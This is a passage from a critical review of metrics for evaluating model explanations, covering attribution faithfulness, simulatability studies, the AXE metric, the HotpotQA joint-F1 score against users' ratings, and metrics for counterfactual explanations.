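Researchers have proposed many alternatives to deletion. If these metrics all ranked attribution methods in the same order, a benchmark's choice of metric would matter little. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using five metrics, six attribution methods, nine image models and five language models. The table gives some of the results for one image model, ResNet-50. Grad-CAM highlights coarse regions of an image, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

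| Method | Deletion (fall in output) | Gap between orders | Consensus | Infidelity (lower is better) | Planted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

The second column compares deleting the most important pixels first with deleting the least important first. Consensus is the similarity between an attribution and the average attribution for several models. Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in the output after random changes to the input. For the last column, the researchers painted patches on some images, reversed those images' labels and trained a model on them. That model can only be right by using the patch, so a faithful attribution should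 highlight it.

Each of the three real methods scores best on at least one metric. The random numbers do badly on most metrics but come close to Grad-CAM on deletion. Deleting random pixels hurts this model almost as much as deleting those Grad-CAM ranks highest, which suggests that much of the effect comes simply from damaging the picture.

Across all models and methods, deletion correlated at only 0.29 with the gap between orders, even though the gap is calculated partly from the deletion score. Deletion's correlation with consensus was about zero. The gap, consensus and infidelity correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.44 to 0.59 in absolute value. But consensus is an odd measure of faithfulness, because a model that works in an unusual way ought to get an unusual explanation, and consensus would penalise that explanation.

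Li and colleagues also combined the metrics into one score, but still no method came first in every case. Integrated gradients did well on ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 but not on ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same design.

Which method scores best also depends on the dataset. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 methods on eight image datasets. Two of the methods were DeepLIFT, which is quick, and DeepSHAP, which averages many DeepLIFT attributions and takes much longer. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of images by most metrics. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images by almost every metric. Gevaert and colleagues advise developers to run a new comparison for each use.

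Faithfulness metrics also disagree on data other than photographs. Barr and colleagues (2023) report this for tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, and *DocXEval* found no correlation between infidelity and any other faithfulness metric on models that read documents. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes, from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues, that researchers should not treat any single metric as authoritative and should report where several metrics disagree.

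Even the same metric can give very different numbers in different software. Le and colleagues calculated infidelity for three attributions of one handwritten digit, using the original code and each of three toolkits.

| Software | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
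| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

The researchers attribute this to different default ways of altering the input. The methods rank in the same order in every row, which is somewhat reassuring, though the comparison covers only one digit. But the same explanation may score 2.36 in one publication and 5,735 in another, so a ranking compiled from published scores would be meaningless.

Le and colleagues also looked for metrics of an explanation's relevance to the user's needs, which Nauta and colleagues call context. None of the 17 toolkits had one. Le and colleagues suspect that user studies are a better way to assess this property.

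### No free lunch

Better software might resolve some of this disagreement, but not all of it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers have defined several criteria for faithfulness, which can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) helps explain why.

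They show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a simple linear model g to the complicated model f around the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over a neighbourhood of x₀

The methods differ in how they measure the loss and which neighbourhood they use. Saliency uses a tiny region around the input, SmoothGrad uses a wider one, and integrated gradients uses the straight path from the baseline to the input.

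Suppose a different bank's model gives a risk score that rises with debts up to €5,000 and is flat after that. For an applicant who owes €9,000, saliency gives debts an attribution of zero, because owing €100 more or less would not change the risk score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives debts a large attribution, because the risk score rises between €0 and €9,000. Both attributions describe the model correctly over their own range, but each would mislead someone interested in the other range.

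The theorem generalises this. Let G be the class of simple models, and let d be the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve over all inputs:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of loss(f, g, x) ]

Any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. This means that if no simple model fits the complicated one everywhere, every simple explanation is wrong somewhere. The exception is a model that is itself simple, such as a linear model, where d = 0 and one explanation can be right for all neighbourhoods.

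Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. Once someone specifies one, a program can find the best explanation. Faithfulness is therefore an indexed metric too, at least for attributions of this kind. The index is a range of inputs, and the sensible range depends on what the explainee wants to know. An applicant who could pay off €100 this month needs a different range from an auditor who is comparing him with customers who have no debts.

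The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests. Its proof constructs the bad neighbourhood around an input chosen to make the explanation fail, and perhaps nobody cares about such inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover methods such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which don't fit its framework. One method could therefore still do well over all the ranges people actually ask about, but the results from M4 and from Gevaert and colleagues give little sign of such a method.

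*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also considers prior knowledge. It examines how much a user who already knows something about a model learns from an explanation of one output. The user learns nothing from common methods without fairly strong assumptions about the model, for instance that it is simple or that its behaviour is stable.

### What people could predict

Even if everyone agreed on a neighbourhood and a metric, we still wouldn't know whether faithful attributions help anybody. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1,150 people they recruited online.

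Their experiment measured simulatability. Participants studied five images together with the model's answers and, in most groups, an attribution for each image. They then predicted the model's answers on seven new images without any attributions. (An attribution shown at this stage might give the answer away without teaching anything about the model.) Each participant did three rounds.

One group saw no attributions. Another saw heatmaps of whatever stood out in the picture, calculated without using the model, to check whether any heatmap would help just by making people pay more attention. Each person was in only one group, so nobody could carry over what they had learned from one method to another.

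The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of the group without attributions and combined the three rounds into a utility score. A score above 1 means that the attributions helped. There were three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model had learned to tell them apart by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants could discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot distinguish by shape.
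- **Foxes.** The model sorted ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes and got half of the ones shown wrong. The aim was to understand its failures.

| Attribution | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
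| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM's heatmaps correctly predicted 78–86% of the model's answers, compared with 56–66% for people without attributions. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image to see what changes, and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant improvements. On leaves, the gains were smaller, and only saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant ones. Saliency was joint first among the real methods on leaves, after being joint last on huskies and wolves. On foxes, no method improved on the roughly 60% of answers that people predicted correctly without attributions.

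Colin and colleagues compared the utility scores with deletion scores. On the two tasks where attributions helped, the methods that helped least had some of the best deletion scores. The overall relationship was weak and possibly negative, and the deletion scores did not indicate that attributions would fail on the foxes.

Six methods and three tasks are too few to show that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. An attribution with no connection to the model presumably doesn't help people predict it, and the unrelated heatmaps brought no clear benefit. But the result counts against the filter that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez recommended, because a filter based on deletion would have tended to keep the methods that helped people least.

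The researchers first considered whether complexity, measured by how well a heatmap compresses as an image file, could explain why attributions failed on the foxes. It could not, although the simplest heatmaps were the most useful for huskies and wolves. They favor the explanation that an attribution shows which part of an image the model uses, but not what about that part matters. Knowing that the model uses the snow is enough to work out its rule for wolves, but a viewer who knows that it uses the foxes' ears still can't tell whether it responds to their shape, their size or something else.

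To test this, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes using a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The higher the estimated similarity, the less the attributions helped, and the foxes had high similarity for every method. So an automatic score tracked usefulness here, though it was not a faithfulness score. It mostly shows whether attributions are the right type of explanation for a task. The researchers found the pattern in the same three tasks it was meant to explain, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

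Testing one method on one task cost about $50, so expense is a weak reason to skip this kind of experiment. However, the participants were laypeople, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the most useful explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert.

### AXE: prediction without people

If useful explanations are those that help people predict a model's output, perhaps a program could do the predicting. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AXE, a metric based on this idea, and cites the experiment by Colin and colleagues as an inspiration. AXE is probably the strongest recent attempt to score attributions without participants or a known right answer. It applies to tabular data and models with yes-or-no outputs.

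Rawal and colleagues start from three principles. Local contextualization means that the metric should not rank the same explanation best for every input. Model relativism means that it should not rank the same explanation best for every model. On-manifold evaluation means that the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic inputs.

Many existing metrics break at least one of these principles. Some compare an attribution with a fixed right answer, such as the coefficients of a linear model. An attribution that gets the order and signs of two features right gets a perfect score whether the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.99 and 0.01. Deletion-type metrics break the third principle, because replacing values creates artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues also show that for any metric that measures fit in an artificial neighbourhood, one can define an attribution method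 that is optimal under that metric by construction. LIME is such a method for one choice of neighbourhood and loss, so a benchmark that uses a similar metric favours LIME.

For each input, AXE works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original input.

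The score is the share of correct predictions over all N inputs:

AXE = (1/N) × Σ 1[ prediction from the top n features of explanation i = f(xᵢ) ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model outputs yes whenever feature X₁ is positive and ignores X₂, and the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For an input at (2, 2), an attribution that ranks X₁ first leads to neighbours that all get a yes from the model, so the prediction is right, whereas one that ranks X₂ first leads to an even mixture of yes and no, and a score of about 0.5. A metric that slightly changes the top feature can miss this difference, because X₁ stays positive after a small change, so the output doesn't change and both attributions score 0. A large enough change reveals the difference but may produce an input unlike any in the data.

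The main experiment concerns fairwashing, which means making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues used models that decide by race or gender on real records but behave differently on the artificial inputs generated by LIME or SHAP, another popular attribution method. As a result, LIME and SHAP attribute the decisions to a harmless decoy feature. The researchers wrote attributions that named the true feature and others that named a decoy, and checked which ones each metric rated better in ten set-ups.

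AXE scored the true attribution above the decoy in all ten cases. A metric that disturbs the most important feature did so in seven, and one that disturbs the unimportant features did so in three. In one lending example, AXE gave the true attribution 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while the metric that disturbs the most important feature gave them 0.03 and 0.15. This is an advantage for an auditor, but the test suits AXE well because the attack works through artificial inputs, which AXE never uses, and because only one feature determines the output on real data.

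In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the same principles to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that make similar predictions in different ways. They argue that a good metric should favour explanations that show how the models differ. The paper repeats the ten fairwashing tests, so it adds to the argument for AXE but provides no new evidence.

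AXE is less suited to this purpose than they suggest. It uses only the data, the attributions and the model's outputs. If two models give the same output for every input in the data, any attribution gets the same AXE score for both, however differently the models work. For example, if a bank's model uses only debts, but the customers with high debts are the same ones who recently changed jobs, an attribution that names years in the job would score as well as one that names debts, because either feature predicts the output. Deletion would catch the error, since changing the years in the job would not change the output.

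AXE therefore measures whether the named features carry enough information to predict the output, much like the mutual-information score of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez. This is close to faithfulness, but a feature can be informative without the model using it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) develops a similar metric, which turns an attribution into a predictor and tests that predictor on new data. Its rankings of four methods correlated at 0.45 and 0.43 with those of two established faithfulness metrics, and the paper classifies it as a faithfulness metric.

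It is harder to see AXE as a measure of how good an explanation is for a reader. Its substitute for the reader has access to the whole dataset, starts with no expectations about the answer and doesn't use the signs of the attributions. In one of the paper's examples, four methods explain why a model predicted diabetes for a patient. SHAP gets a perfect score of 1.0 and LIME gets 0.6. SHAP counts the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME counts it as evidence for diabetes. The patient would want to know which is right, but AXE would give SHAP the same score if all its signs were reversed. A language model that reads the explanation and then predicts the output, as in the ALMANACS benchmark, is a closer substitute for a person.

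The number of features, n, could represent how much a particular reader can take in, with perhaps n = 2 for a loan applicant and n = 20 for an auditor. Rawal and colleagues instead suggest combining the scores for all values of n into one number. This makes AXE more convenient as a benchmark but removes the one setting that might have described the reader. Neither of their papers includes a study with people, so we don't know whether attributions that score higher on AXE help people predict a model's outputs better.

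## The HotpotQA leaderboard: one score against users' ratings

Many machine-learning tests have a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores. *HotpotQA* (Yang et al., 2018) introduced a question-answering test whose leaderboard scores systems on their explanations as well as their answers. The test is therefore already a computational benchmark for explanation quality, though only for one kind of explanation.

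A system receives a question and paragraphs from ten Wikipedia articles. Two of the articles contain the information it needs, and the other eight are distractors. The system has to answer the question and pick out the sentences that support its answer. These sentences serve as the explanation. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, marked the supporting sentences for about 113,000 questions.

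### Half marks for a useless explanation

The leaderboard ranks systems by a score called joint-F1. It uses precision (P), the share of the selected sentences that are right, and recall (R), the share of the right sentences that the system selected. A program calculates the same two numbers for the words of the answer, multiplies them and combines the results:

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(sentences)

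R(joint) = R(answer) × R(sentences)

joint-F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / [P(joint) + R(joint)]

The final score is the average over all questions.

One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. To check the answer, the reader needs one sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and another that gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². A typical system answered correctly, but showed the sentence about Ghanzi's location and an irrelevant one about the town's size. Half of the sentences it showed were needed, and it showed half of the needed sentences, so its joint-F1 is 0.5. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, point out that this explanation is useless to the reader because it doesn't give the desert's area.

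A few variations show what the score misses.

| Answer | Sentences shown | Joint-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 km² | Ghanzi's location, Ghanzi's size | 0.50 |
| 900,000 km² | Ghanzi's location | 0.67 |
| 900,000 km² | The Kalahari's area | 0.67 |
| The size of Ghanzi | Ghanzi's size | 0 |

The two middle rows get the same score, although only the sentence about the Kalahari's area contains the answer. In the last row, the explanation makes it obvious that the system has misunderstood the question. Schuff and colleagues argue that an explanation deserves more than zero when it lets the user see such a failure.

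Still, there is a good reason to score answers and sentences together. *Compiled Memory* (2026), which uses joint-F1 as its main measure on HotpotQA, describes an early version of its method that improved the answers but chose worse sentences. A score for answers alone would have shown only the improvement.

### Fifteen systems and 75 raters

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested whether the leaderboard's scores match what users think of the explanations. They assumed faithfulness and studied only qualities that a reader can judge without access to the model.

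The researchers chose ten systems that developers had submitted to the leaderboard and built five artificial ones, such as a system that gives the right answers with randomly chosen sentences. They recruited 75 crowd workers in the United States, five for each system, and showed each worker 25 questions with one system's answers and explanations. After each question, the workers said whether the answer was correct. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the explanation helped them decide this and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached its answer. The researchers recorded how long this took. At the end, the workers rated the system's usability and the mental effort required.

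The table gives average ratings for four submitted systems and four artificial ones. "Marked sentences" are those the crowd workers had marked as right.

| System | Joint-F1 | Usability (0–100) | Helps to judge the answer (1–7) | Helps to understand the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.77 | 97.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| HGN | 0.71 | 90.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| IRC | 0.59 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
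| GRN | 0.58 | 68.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Right answers, marked sentences | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Right answers, all sentences | 0.12 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Random answers, marked sentences | 0.02 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Right answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The system with random answers has a joint-F1 of almost zero because its answers are wrong. But people found its explanations fairly helpful for judging the answers, presumably because the marked sentences showed that the answers were wrong. They found the same explanations nearly useless for understanding how the system had reached its answers. This illustrates Miller's point that an explanation can be good for one question and bad for another.

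Schuff and colleagues also point to the system that shows every sentence from all ten articles, about 41 on average. People rated it slightly more usable than the one that shows only the marked sentences, and Schuff and colleagues take this to suggest that HotpotQA's designers misjudged what users need. This is weak evidence, because the usability score comes from four questions answered by five people, and the 2.5-point gap amounts to a total of three steps on a seven-point scale across all 20 answers. People preferred the marked sentences on both ratings of the explanations themselves.

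### How closely the score follows the ratings

Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how automatic scores relate to users' ratings. It is 1 if two measures agree on the order of every pair, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Joint-F1 correlated moderately with ratings of how well explanations helped people understand the system, but most correlations between scores and ratings were below 0.5.

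A τ of 0.5 means that two measures agree on three pairs out of four, leaving ties aside, so that result is less damning than it may sound. Nine of the submitted systems have an official joint-F1 score. In the published averages for these nine, joint-F1 and usability put 25 of 30 pairs in the same order, again without ties. Joint-F1 agrees with the rating for understanding on 21 of 33 pairs, and with the rating for judging answers on only 10 of 26. Many of the differences in this last rating are tiny, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But how good joint-F1 looks clearly depends on which rating it is compared with.

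The researchers also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden factors behind many correlated measurements. It gave them four:

- **Answers.** The automatic scores for answers fell together with people's judgements of whether the answers were correct.
- **Sentences.** The automatic scores for the choice of sentences fell together with joint-F1.
- **Ratings of explanations.** Both ratings of the explanations and the usability rating fell together with joint precision, joint recall and a score called LocA.
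- **Length.** The number of sentences fell together with the number of words.

Joint-F1 therefore shares no factor with any human rating. Schuff and colleagues take this as evidence that it does not measure any quality users perceive. However, their method assigns each measurement to only one factor, and joint precision and joint recall, from which joint-F1 is calculated, were both grouped with human ratings. It would be strange if both were related to users' opinions and joint-F1 were not. The contrast with answers is more convincing. People's judgements of correctness were strongly linked to the factor for answer scores, at 0.80, while no automatic score was comparably linked to one particular rating of explanations.

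Earlier studies of free-text explanations also found weak correlations. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 3,566 explanations that models had written for their answers about images, and compared the ratings with ten automatic scores. Most of these scores measure how similar an explanation is to one written by a person. The best score had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings. One difficulty is that an answer can have several good explanations. For example, the answer that a girl in a picture is happy could be explained by her smile or by the goal her team has just scored, and these explanations have hardly a word in common. The best correlation was 0.44 on a dataset with simple explanations, but 0.14 on one that required more speculation about what was going on.

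In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) studied explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. According to Schuff and colleagues, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at 0.39 with people's ratings, while people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82 with each other. Scores that compare meanings did better than scores that count shared words.

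Newer scores can match people's ratings more closely than these older ones. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) reports rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.85 between a language model's ratings and people's. But *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of scores for generated text, describes the correlations for such automated judges as low to moderate and highly variable. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) finds only weak alignment for a different type of explanation.

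### Goodhart's law

A score that matches users' ratings today may stop matching them. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the first systems to get a high joint-F1 do so because they select sentences that readers need. Developers then tune new systems to raise the score, and some of the gains may come from imitating quirks in how the crowd workers marked sentences, which doesn't help readers. The score keeps rising but becomes a worse measure of usefulness.

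To look for this effect, Schuff and colleagues correlated joint-F1 with users' ratings for systems submitted within a 12-month window, and moved the window along three years of submissions. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low and even negative.

Goodhart's law predicts this, but the correlation could also fall because later systems have similar scores. Chance differences between raters can then easily reverse the systems' order, even if joint-F1 is as good a measure as ever. With ten systems over three years, each window also contains only a few. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need ratings for many more submissions, including early and late ones with a similar spread of scores.

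The score was still of some use, since FE2H on ALBERT came first among the submitted systems on both joint-F1 and users' ratings of usability.

### When people prefer the less helpful system

So far, users' ratings have been the standard for judging the scores. But a rating is only a user's opinion of an explanation, and users can be wrong about what helps them.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level. A simulated AI gave advice with one of two kinds of explanation: a list of the ingredients it had recognised, or four pictures of meals it considered similar. Of the 65 people who saw both kinds, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. They were about equally accurate overall with either kind, but when the AI's advice was wrong, they gave the right answer 63%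 of the time with the pictures and only 48% with the lists, so the explanations most of them preferred made mistakes harder to catch.

The researchers also tested simulatability by asking people to predict the AI's decision. The preference reversed, with 62% favouring the pictures, and accuracy was 64% for both. People who have to predict an AI's decision must pay attention to its explanations, but people making their own decisions can ignore them, so success at prediction may not carry over to decisions. This matters for the experiment by Colin and colleagues, which measured how well people could predict a model after studying its attributions.

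*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a later experiment that varied how 199 participants received the explanations. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to see them, or make their own choice first. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for the other designs and 49% for people without AI. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse on these questions.

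The explanations in these designs had the same content, so the difference came from how people encountered them. Even a metric that takes the receiver and the task as inputs would miss this difference unless it also included the interface. Participants who enjoy mental effort also improved more than those who don't.

The 2020 study by Schuff and colleagues compared joint-F1 with a measure closer to real benefit. Forty people judged whether answers to HotpotQA questions were correct, using either the marked sentences or the explanations of one of three systems. Of the three systems, the one with the highest joint-F1 helped people least. The share of correct judgements was 9.2% higher with the system in second place and 10.8% higher with the one in third.

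The same study introduced LocA, which checks whether the answer appears in the explanation:

LocA = I / (A + O)

where A is the number of answers, I the number that appear inside the explanation and O the number that appear outside it. The ideal value is 1. A higher LocA went with fewer wrong answers that people accepted as right, in exact order for all three systems. But three systems can come in only six orders, so a perfect match has a one in six chance of happening by luck, and the researchers compared many scores with many measures. In the larger 2022 study, LocA ranked a system called S2G-large last among the submitted systems, while users rated it the third most usable. A score that passes one small test can fail the next.

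### Intersubjective quality

Although ratings vary with the person, the purpose and the interface, Schuff and colleagues argue that explanation quality is more than a matter of taste. They accept Hilton's view that someone explains something *to someone*, and they agree that no definition of a good explanation can be universal. A perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to a person who speaks only English, but it will serve most Spanish speakers in much the same way. They therefore call quality intersubjective, meaning that similar people share it. Researchers can measure it objectively within a suitable group of recipients, and the result holds for that group. Researchers commonly divide recipients into developers, experts in the field of application and lay users, though Schuff and colleagues think finer groups could work better.

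This is a good answer to relativism because an indexed metric could then take a group as its input instead of each individual user. Their study doesn't test the idea, since all the participants came from one broad group. The participants also didn't agree very closely. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.30 on whether an explanation helped people judge the answer and 0.33 on whether it helped them understand the system.

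Schuff and colleagues reply that they wanted people's subjective opinions and never expected them to be uniform. An average can be reliable even when individuals differ, provided there are enough of them, but five people per system is not many. Low agreement may also mean that "US crowd workers" is too broad a group. Specifying the group is not enough either, because ratings also depend on the purpose. The people who rated the system with random answers were from the same group and saw the same explanations, but their ratings were 5.4 for one purpose and 2.1 for another.

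### Several scores and regular checks

Schuff and colleagues would keep automatic scores, but they advise checking each one against human judgments, using several of them and continuing to test explanations on users.

A new leaderboard has too few systems for such a check, so Schuff and colleagues accept a grace period in which its organisers can only assume that the scores are reasonable. Once there are a handful of systems, the organisers should compare the scores with ratings and measures of behaviour, such as how accurately people make decisions. They should repeat the comparison periodically because of Goodhart's law. They should also do it separately for different groups, since a score that works for high-school students may not work for researchers. The organisers should ask for comments too. One participant complained that an explanation covered only one of the two players in the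 question, which gave Schuff and colleagues the idea for a score that measures whether an answer fits its question. Some people who use automatic scores already check them informally. One of nine interviewed for *ExCritique* (2026) said they trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement.

Schuff and colleagues propose using Pareto fronts to rank systems on several scores without averaging them, so nobody has to decide how much weight each score gets. A system is in the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This is the same filter described earlier for the metrics of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez. All the systems in the first front share first place. The organisers then remove them and repeat the procedure to find second place and each place after it.

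If nobody decides which of the six measures from the user study matter more, eight of the 15 systems share first place. One of them gives random answers with the marked sentences. People rated it as almost unusable, but no other system was both as quick and as easy to judge, so none beats it on every measure. Leaving out either time or mental effort would remove it from first place, but somebody would have to decide that the omitted measure doesn't count.

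## Counterfactual explanations: seven metrics against the ratings of 167 people

Counterfactual explanations ought to be easier to score than supporting sentences, because they state their own foil. If a bank tells an applicant that its model would have approved the loan had their debts been €4,000, a program can check this by running the model on the changed application. It can also count the changes and measure their size. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) use scores of this kind in *RecourseBench*, a benchmark of 27 methods for generating counterfactuals. They call evaluation criteria "inherently context-dependent", and their website offers preset profiles such as Balanced, Quality and Speed. These profiles reflect what the person comparing the methods wants, not who will receive the explanations.

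Felix Liedeker's team tested whether such scores match people's judgements in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026).

### The seven metrics

The team chose seven context-free metrics.

| Metric | What a program calculates |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features the counterfactual changes |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data |
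| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The probability the model gives to the new outcome, times the probability a second model gives to it |
| Trust score | The counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class, divided by its distance from its own class |
| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, according to SHAP, belongs to features the counterfactual changes |

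If x is the original input and x′ is the counterfactual, the formulas for sparsity and proximity are:

Sparsity(x, x′) = Σ 1[xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ]

Proximity(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Low values mean few changes and small changes.

For example, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) dataset describes mushrooms by 22 features, such as odour and gill size. Suppose a model classifies a mushroom as edible if it smells of almond, anise or nothing and its spore print is not green, and as poisonous otherwise. A mushroom with a pungent odour, narrow gills and a black spore print is then classified as poisonous. Each counterfactual below would change the classification to edible.

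| Change | Sparsity | Proximity (a column for each category) | Proximity (numbered categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour from pungent to none | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Odour from pungent to almond | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Odour from pungent to none, gills from narrow to broad | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Proximity has two columns because categories such as odour must be converted to numbers, and there is more than one way to do this. One way gives each category its own variable, set to 0 or 1, so each changed feature alters two variables. Another numbers the odours in the order the dataset lists them, so almond is 1, none is 7 and pungent is 8. With this numbering, changing the odour to almond counts as a much bigger change than changing both the odour and the gills.

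*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust score to show when a model's prediction is likely to be right. For a counterfactual, a high score means that the changed input resembles real examples of the new class more than examples of any other class.

### How the scores compared with the ratings

The team used one method to generate 85 counterfactuals from three datasets. The models classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, people into seven levels of obesity, and patients as having heart disease or not. The 167 participants, recruited online, judged whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 ratings on each question. The researchers combined the ratings of these five qualities into an overall quality score.

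| Dataset | Metrics | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Trust score | 0.307 with overall quality |
| All three | The other six | Between −0.1 and 0.1 with overall quality |
| Mushrooms | Several, including sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 with detail, satisfaction and overall quality |
| Obesity levels | Diversity, trust score and completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings, including plausibility, satisfaction and overall quality |
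| Heart disease | All seven | None significant |

Across all the data, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality. The correlation was 0.307, which is close to the best that *e-ViL* found for text explanations and means that the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The differences between the datasets are more interesting than these overall figures.

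### Why a change of sign matters more than a weak correlation

Diversity correlated negatively with overall quality on the mushroom dataset and positively on the obesity dataset. This is a bigger problem for a context-free metric than a consistently weak correlation would be. If a metric correlated at 0.2 with people's ratings on every dataset, choosing the explanation with the better score would still work slightly better than choosing at random. Researchers might also be able to improve the metric or combine it with others.

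The correlation between diversity and people's ratings changes sign between these datasets. A context-free benchmark has to count high diversity either for an explanation or against it, so it will tend to rank the explanations for one of the datasets in reverse order. Measuring diversity more accurately would only make the wrong ranking more consistent. Pooling the datasets hides the problem, because opposite correlations can cancel out to near zero.

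An indexed metric could count diversity differently for mushrooms and obesity, but someone would first have to find out which direction suits each task. The researchers suggest that the number of classes may partly explain the difference. A poisonous mushroom has only one possible foil, while a person at one obesity level has six. Another possibility is that people want different things from the two explanations, because they can change their diet but not how a mushroom smells.

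Chance does not obviously explain the change of sign. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, even the gap between a correlation of −0.38 on one dataset and 0.37 on another would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, seven metrics, six ratings and three datasets give 126 correlations, and about six of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Another study should check the result for diversity in particular before anyone builds a theory on it.

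### Which changes people preferred

The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity levels. This is correct only if higher ratings mean better explanations, but the printed scale runs from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely not). The researchers would therefore have had to reverse the ratings before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the negative correlations would mean that people preferred mushroom explanations with more changes.

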